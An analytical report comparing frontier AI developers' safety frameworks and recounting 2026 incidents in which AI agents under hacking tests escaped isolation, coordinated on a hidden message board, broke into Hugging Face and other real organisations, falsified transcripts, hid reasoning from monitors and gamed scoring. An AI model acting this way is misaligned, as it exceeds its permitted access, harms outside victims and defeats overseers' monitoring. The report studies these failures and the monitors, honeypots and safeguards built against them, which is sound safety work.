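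A separate study in *Nature* tested voters' views of actual candidates. It assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot favouring either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that this is considerably more than a campaign video advertisement usually achieves.

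These effects were measured in survey answers, and few would translate directly into votes. Participants in the larger study were paid to take part, whereas a real voter can leave the conversation. The models tested are also old now. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier research for often relying on one family of models or on outdated ones, and for lacking direct comparisons with real campaign advertisements. It sets out to make that comparison with newer models.

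Persuasion meets OpenAI's criterion of being measurable, arguably better than biological risk does, since OpenAI has to test biological risk through proxies. It is probably also net new, which for OpenAI includes outcomes that were impossible at the same scale or cost, because no campaign in 2021 could afford a nine-minute conversation with every voter. Whether it is irremediable is debatable, because most of the effect fades within a month, but the result of an election held in the meantime would stand.

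OpenAI has a case on the remaining criterion, severity. A ten-point shift in opinion is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths without a long chain of further events. But OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, so a manipulated election counts only if it leads to violence or economic loss. Someone who thinks a fair election matters in itself would reject that definition regardless of the evidence. OpenAI could have made this choice of values explicit, but it wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criteria they fail.

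The experiments give some support to OpenAI's other argument, that society has to deal with the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A propagandist who can do that doesn't need a frontier model, so withholding one would achieve little. But the two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference came from choices OpenAI made in training after the model's basic abilities were in place. A test before release could detect a jump of that size, and the company could then decide whether to accept it.

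Persuasion also covers more than political opinion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports removing persuasion but expresses some concern about manipulation and deception. A model that could not swing an election might still talk an engineer into giving it a password. OpenAI partly covers this risk under long-range autonomy, whose definition includes tricking people during an attack, but long-range autonomy is a research category.

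### How the lists compare with ordinary risk management

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies' frameworks, including how they choose risks. The researchers, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

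The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%. Nine of the twelve companies covered two to four kinds of risk, and only Google DeepMind covered all four that the researchers suggested: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. Most companies gave no reasons for what they left out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria but did not explain why excluded risks, such as persuasion, fail to meet them. No company published the probability or severity scores it would need for a calculation like the one above.

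Companies scored lowest on finding new kinds of risk. Nine scored 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. But Meta scored 50% on a related criterion, for a process to spot new risks after release.

The researchers graded only what the frameworks promise, so a company would score well for promising to search for new risks even if it never did, and badly if it searched hard without mentioning it. The scores also involve judgement, and some are out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates its current four thresholds and the selection criteria published in the Risk Report. The difference between 33% and 34% is therefore not meaningful, but strict grading can't easily explain the near-zero marks for unknown risks.

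Ziosi and colleagues' comparison of the safety frameworks with international standards helps explain those marks. Under a standard such as ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, an organisation looks for risks by considering where harm could come from, who could suffer it, and how much the organisation does not know. The safety frameworks mostly start from a fixed set of risks instead. Ziosi and colleagues recommend selection criteria much like OpenAI's, including measurability. But criteria can only select from risks that someone has already identified, and Ziosi and colleagues also want companies to show how they identify them.

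AI developers' thresholds have a similar problem. They describe what a model can do, but usually leave readers to work out how likely harm is at that level. In aviation, the accepted limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which specifies both how bad an event is and how often it may happen.

One defence of developers is that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for an industry with so little experience. Existing standards do not offer a ready solution, because most were written for older kinds of AI or not for AI at all, and researchers have barely tested the established techniques for finding hazards on frontier models. Collman and colleagues concede that new industries usually take decades to develop good risk management, and that society tolerated mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point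 seat belt. They answer that car crashes, however many there are, cannot end civilisation. This argument will convince people who think advanced AI could end civilisation, but few others.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. The field's youth is also a poor excuse for going backwards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped the company's earlier promise to keep looking for new categories. The critic of that version welcomed the change, saying the promise "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". If so, the current framework's low mark at least reflects what OpenAI was actually doing, but OpenAI thought the search worth promising when the field was even younger.

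## What happened when cyber capability had a category at one developer and none at another?

Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for hacking ability, and OpenAI's has two. In 2026 both companies built models that could find unknown flaws in major software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic withheld its model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, although its policy did not require this. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating and released it to the public two days later.

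### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It first held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before an internal launch, because it was worried by signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. Testing showed a large jump in hacking ability. With minimal human steering, the model found zero-day flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases turned them into working exploits. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

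Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports the main test results. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and it solved every challenge every time. It scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a general description. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67.

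A third test used flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla has since fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered and asked it to turn them into an attack that could run its own code and copy a secret. Mythos Preview reliably built working exploits from these flaws, while Opus 4.6 had earlier done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

The Firefox result is less impressive than it first appears, because almost every success in the 250 trials relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps an attack on one web page away from the rest of the computer. The model still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two flaws, and overall it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. Outside testers also found a large improvement, though the model failed on some of their harder targets.

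None of this counted against the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic added a footnote to the system card to make clear that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had gone through the policy's four categories and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low:

| Category | Anthropic's finding for Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Risk very low but not negligible |
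| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Risk low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misalignment | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated research | Threshold not reached, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

Anthropic added that the risk from novel weapons would stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability". The policy alone would have allowed Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to anyone, with the usual filters for biology and chemistry. A model could make ransomware attacks on hospitals far more common without changing any of the four ratings.

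Anthropic did have a cyber category elsewhere, in the compliance framework it wrote for regulators. The Frontier Model Forum was probably counting this framework when it wrote, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that every member firm has a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview under both documents. But when it explained the release decision, it cited the test results and the danger of giving attackers the same abilities as defenders, and did not mention any requirement of the compliance framework.

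In place of a general release, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. The hope is that they will find and fix flaws before attackers have a model this good. Anthropic monitors three kinds of use:

- prohibited use, such as writing computer worms, which almost never has an innocent purpose;
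- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which is sometimes innocent;
- ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is usually innocent.

The monitors did not block anything for Glasswing partners, because the partners needed to do much of this work. Anthropic relied on vetting them instead. For future models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual uses.

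Anthropic did much the same in June with a newer model, which it released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and at first only a small number of trusted partners could use it, beginning with those in Glasswing. Deciding what Fable 5 should block is difficult because defenders and criminals scanning code for weaknesses may send identical requests. Anthropic asked for outside criticism of what it chose to block and invited security researchers to report jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards.

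Anthropic kept this arrangement for its next version, Mythos 5.1, but now gives access to vetted individuals as well as organisations, and uses the model's capabilities in a security product available to all its enterprise customers. This may be justified, since more defenders can now fix their software. But the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for deciding how many people should have access to a model that hacks this well.

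### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and the company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Testing was still under way. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent, including during training. It also said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

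OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. Part of the delay came from a separate two-week pause in some training, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was therefore never officially Critical while lacking adequate safeguards, so the promise to halt development was not fully tested.

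OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and work by human experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. Since Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less text. During the test, it discovered two zero-day flaws and used them in an attack.

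The experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it used several flaws together to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's Firefox test, where the sandbox was missing. It still doesn't obviously meet the Critical threshold, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The expert results that OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had other results, but it seems to have accepted a rating that it could have avoided by reading its own threshold narrowly. A company that treated the threshold as an obstacle would probably have argued about the word "many". But the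 rating did not prevent the release, so OpenAI had less reason to argue.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, as a guard against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of five attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 36% of the time. For Sol, with a 41% chance per attempt, the figure would be 93%.

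Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards can still stop a request that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI uses separate classifiers to detect misuse, looks for patterns across a high-risk user's conversations, and has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed against the whole system.

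To reduce the danger from the model itself, OpenAI relied on better training and on monitors that can stop unauthorised actions. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the runs that simulated the original test environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which takes considerable computing power. However, it had also found that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating content out of the reasoning that the monitors read.

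OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, describing it in *Safety overview* (2026) as its most capable widely deployed model. It restricted access to the abilities behind the Critical rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some not directly related to security.

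### Hacking in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's first warning about Astra. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 186-page report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It has no chapter on cyberattacks and gives them no rating or threshold.

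A security blogger who read the report for its treatment of hacking, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), nevertheless called it the "single heaviest driver of change in the whole document". The post runs together Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 when it describes Anthropic's decision to delay general release, but it gives detailed examples from elsewhere in the report:

- Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported the lower rating.
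- It is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because a hacking campaign can look harmless one request at a time. It had caught several attackers using stolen accounts only by looking across many requests.
- It includes hacking when it measures distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. An attempt counts as successful if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy gets better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology.

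Anthropic also guards its models' hacking ability against copying in practice, through its defences against distillation. A model using software tools often writes short explanations between steps, which are useful for training a copy. For Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase these explanations. In Anthropic's tests, its defences clearly reduced what a copy learned about hacking and coding, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic acknowledged that the defences were "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

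So hacking affected the report a good deal without being a category in it. But the misalignment rating covers only one of the two dangers OpenAI planned for, a model that attacks someone on its own initiative. The other is a criminal who gets past Fable 5's safeguards and uses the model to break into a bank. This second danger is close to the one that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and the August report has no rating for it.

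The lack of a cyber category also affects what Anthropic must publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company's Risk Reports to estimate the risk remaining after safeguards for each listed threat model. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks relate to misalignment or automated research. A large improvement in hacking ability alone would not trigger this duty. In practice it often might lead to an analysis, because Anthropic recognises that a misaligned model can do more damage if it hacks well, but the company would have to make that connection itself.

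The public learned of Astra's possible Critical rating the day after OpenAI's staff reached their conclusion. Anthropic published its findings on Mythos Preview six weeks after its employees began using the model, though it may have discovered the model's hacking ability partway through that period.

### Did Anthropic's list fail?

A critic of Anthropic's policy could say that its list of risk categories failed to guide the release decision, so the company's leaders had to use their own judgement. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, yet its stated framework for managing catastrophic risks gave it no reason to hold the model back, and releasing the model in April would not have broken any promise in that framework. The public was relying on the company's leaders to notice the danger and accept the commercial cost of acting on it.

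One reply is that Anthropic never meant the list to be the only basis for release decisions. It describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement, makes clear that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic (2026) explained that this had always been true and that it was clarifying the wording after comments from readers. In the current version, Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in cases that its commitments do not cover. On this view, Anthropic used its wider judgement alongside a short policy, as it had intended.

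In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it "odd, even now" to leave hacking out of the core threat models. Thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. Still, thezvi approves of how both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently decided what to release and when.

Thezvi also expects companies to treat their thresholds loosely in both directions. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will probably change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, but if a model is obviously dangerous and technically below the threshold, the company will probably act as though it had crossed. Thezvi regrets this, because the original purpose of these policies was to agree on a company's response before it had a product it wanted to sell.

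If thezvi is right, whether hacking is on a developer's list of risk categories matters less than it first appears, since leaders will use their judgement anyway. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra fits this view, because the company had to interpret vague wording and chose a cautious reading. But a published threshold at least makes it embarrassing to ignore a danger. If OpenAI had rated Astra only High, people could have compared that decision with the framework's wording and OpenAI's test results. They had no such standard for judging Anthropic's decision in June that Fable 5's safeguards against hacking were good enough.

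A developer can set a threshold for cyber capability and still respond flexibly. OpenAI had a threshold and gave its testers and defenders more access than the public. Anthropic had no cyber category and set up Project Glasswing, which keeps a dangerous ability from most people while giving it to those who can use it for defence. A cyber category would not have prevented Anthropic from doing this, so Glasswing does not show that judgement allows a more flexible response than a threshold does.

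The defence is right about what Anthropic promised, and the company deserves credit for acting when it didn't have to. But the defence also depends on Anthropic having looked beyond its list. Nobody in this argument thinks Anthropic should have based the April decision on its four categories alone. The disagreement is over whether outsiders should trust the company to look beyond the list next time, perhaps when a competitor is about to release a similar model. One good decision is some reason to trust it, but not a very strong one.

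### Is a category necessary, and is it enough?

The two companies reached similar arrangements by different routes:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber threshold in its main policy | None | High and Critical |
| First public warning | 7 April, with the decision to withhold the model | 7 August, before testing was complete |
| General release | June, using a newer model | 3 September |
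| Version for the public | Fable 5, which blocks high-risk cyber tasks | Astra, with restricted cyber access |
| Fuller cyber access | Glasswing partners, later other vetted users | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue |

Mythos Preview shows that a company can restrain itself without a cyber category in its main policy, so such a category isn't strictly necessary. The category may still make a difference, since a rule can be useful even if some people would behave well without it. Anthropic was also subject to other rules about hacking, through its compliance framework and a California law already in force, so the case can't show what a company would do with no cyber category of any kind.

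Whether a risk category is enough to restrain a developer depends on what counts as restraint. If it means keeping a model from the public, Astra shows that even the highest rating is not enough, though OpenAI's framework was never meant to work that way. If it means limiting the dangerous ability, OpenAI did show restraint. But Anthropic imposed similar limits without a threshold, so OpenAI might have done the same without one.

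The category probably affected how OpenAI prepared. The company had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026 and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, so when Astra arrived, OpenAI could extend protections already in use. This may help explain why OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, while Anthropic took about two months from withholding Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5. OpenAI may also simply have been in more of a hurry, or Anthropic's safeguards may have taken longer for technical reasons.

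The cases are not independent either. OpenAI made its decision about Astra four months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and soon after the embarrassing Hugging Face break-in had shown what OpenAI's own models could do. OpenAI would have had strong reasons to restrict Astra's hacking ability whatever its framework contained, so we can't separate the effect of the category from the effects of Anthropic's decision and the break-in.

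It can be hard to tell whether a company is showing restraint. In the August report, Anthropic revealed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no current plans to release it externally. This could be a safety decision, but thezvi points out that the model might also be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might not want to help its competitors catch up. Anthropic's staff can still use the model, and an analyst quoted by Axios worried that the company would pull ahead if it kept developing models internally while others slowed down.

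Better evidence would come from cases where a company's leaders wanted to release a model and a risk category stopped them, or where they released a model despite knowing about a danger that no category covered. Neither Mythos Preview nor Astra is such a case. Such cases may exist, but a company that knowingly released a model with an uncovered danger would have little reason to say so.

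## What did the 2026 break-ins during testing show about risks that arise before release?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also attacked real organisations during tests. Hacking was already one of OpenAI's risk categories, but its framework's main check came at release, after the harm had occurred.

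### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models took part in the break-in. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other was Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

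OpenAI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that help keep OpenAI's products within their assigned task. That left the test environment as the main protection. It was supposed to isolate each agent (a copy of a model working by itself with software tools) from the internet and the other agents, but all the agents shared one service that supplied software packages.

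Agents had been misusing that service since the spring. In May, during training, one of them left a note there asking other agents for a file it couldn't reach. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI had at least three chances to understand what was going on:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
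| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

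By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. Many were stuck on their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program had no such check,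 so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They got from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the project "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning.

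Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected a separate attack, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably looking for the same intruder. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

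### Why nobody stopped it

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring techniques with lessons from the incident.

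On 27 June, staff looked at the message board and let the test continue. Better monitors would not have prevented this mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, and wrote that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The staff's reaction is understandable, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test seems to be doing its job. In July, the security team treated the takeover of the package service as a security problem, and found and closed the hole. That would have been the right response to a human intruder. But the agents that had found the first hole were still running the same kind of test, with the same impossible tasks, and they found another. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always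 fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

This account of what staff knew, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues mostly examined the last week of that period. Their investigation did not cover the warnings from training or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The investigators had unusually good access to the agents' transcripts, so their account of the attack is much better supported than anyone's account of the oversight.

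### Other attacks during tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases, and the company added a fourth in September. In all four, a testing partner had built the exercise, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it did. Real organisations suffered break-ins each time:

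- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
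- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the first three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation. It changed its mind after closer study. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from different points in the attack and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so its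 original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now thinks that its models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

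The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute, unlike Anthropic's partner, had deliberately given the model internet access. Mythos 5 then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute reported on 4 August. No harm to outsiders is known. The incident led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk that month.

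OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in another of the institute's tests. The model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

Meta and Google have confirmed cases too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

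| Case | Harm to outsiders | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Actual | Timing, and safeguard, because agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had tested |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Actual | Timing; safeguard, because the isolation was missing; and measurement, because audits missed the misalignment |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute | None known | Timing and measurement |
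| GPT-5.6 Sol at the UK institute | None known | Timing |
| Meta's and Google's models | Actual | Timing |

### The rules applied at the wrong moment

The Hugging Face attack seems to fall within the risks that OpenAI's framework covers. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February, and its framework addresses this situation by requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model.

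But that rule is hard to apply to a test. Only a few employees used the research model, so its internal use looks small, but the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. A rule written with employees in mind could easily miss use on that scale.

The behaviour that made the attack possible belongs to other categories. The agents worked for days without human direction, which is long-range autonomy, and they got around the controls on them, which is close to what OpenAI calls undermining safeguards. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were only research categories with no thresholds, so OpenAI had not promised to stop however much of this behaviour appeared in May or June.

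A release review would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was never a candidate for release. The attack on Hugging Face could still have happened if OpenAI had followed its release process perfectly.

Anthropic had the opposite gap, with a threshold for misalignment but none for hacking. Its misalignment threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, and a model in a contractor's hacking exercise is not clearly such a system.

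Its cases also show that harm during testing can go unnoticed until after the release decision. Anthropic discovered the January attack in August, long after it had released Opus 4.6. It discovered the Mythos 5 attack in late July, after giving the model to outside partners in June. Anthropic normally runs these tests before release, so it probably approved Mythos 5 without knowing that the model had already broken into a real company, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's own logs.

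Someone could object that these incidents have no bearing on the lists. OpenAI's list is meant to prevent severe harm, and the incidents fell far short of OpenAI's definition of it. Anthropic also believes its four incidents would not have happened if its partner's environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is a matter of ordinary computer security.

The objection is right that adding a category called "breaking out of tests" would have changed nothing if its requirements still took effect only at release. But the small scale of the harm is not very reassuring. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for information about a scoring program, and they did far less than their access allowed. A model with the same abilities and a worse objective could have reached the same servers. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control, one of the severe risks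 its lists are supposed to cover.

A company also has to decide how tightly to contain a model before testing shows how dangerous it is, and better rules can't completely remove that difficulty. The sensible course is to assume that a new model is at least as capable as the last one, with some margin. By July, OpenAI had months of evidence that its models were good at hacking, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability.

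### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure enough. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that these measures came at "great cost" and delayed its research.

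The broadest change is that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, the requirement covers all tool use. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue the test unless the staff on call had a reason to stop it.

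OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. A developer under commercial pressure would be tempted to save money by not monitoring research models that customers will never see, even though one such model did most of the damage in July.

OpenAI also began requiring Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them. The company then restricted their use for a period before making them more widely available as coding agents. This moves part of the release process earlier, when it could have caught a model like the one in July.

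OpenAI has said it needs an approach beyond its current framework, but version 2 was still in place in November. Until OpenAI writes the new rules into a published framework, it can probably loosen many of them without breaking a formal commitment.

### The honeypot test

OpenAI built a new test to find out whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag as a trap, or honeypot, in the systems around the test. A model could get this flag only by attacking something outside its assignment, so a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often it fails at the real task.

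In this test, Sol, without production safeguards, attacked in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training generally, but says it did not build training environments to target this test. That makes the result more impressive than if Astra had been trained on honeypots.

The test was still narrow. It used two planted services and one kind of task, and OpenAI warned that a result of zero did not show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. Both models also wrote a good deal about how OpenAI might be testing or grading them. Astra's comments on this were mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that identifies a possible trap may avoid it for that reason alone.

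The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from hacking exercises in which other AI models simulated the internet. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

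These results have the reverse problem, because Astra might behave better towards real targets. It often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted genuine flaws in the simulation. The institute did not know how much this affected the results. But while attacking real systems, Mythos 5 also stated that its surroundings were simulated. Together, the two tests suggest that Astra is much better than Sol at staying within a task when the limits are clear, but that it can still go badly wrong when someone forgets to state them. That happened in all four of Anthropic's incidents, where none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

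### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

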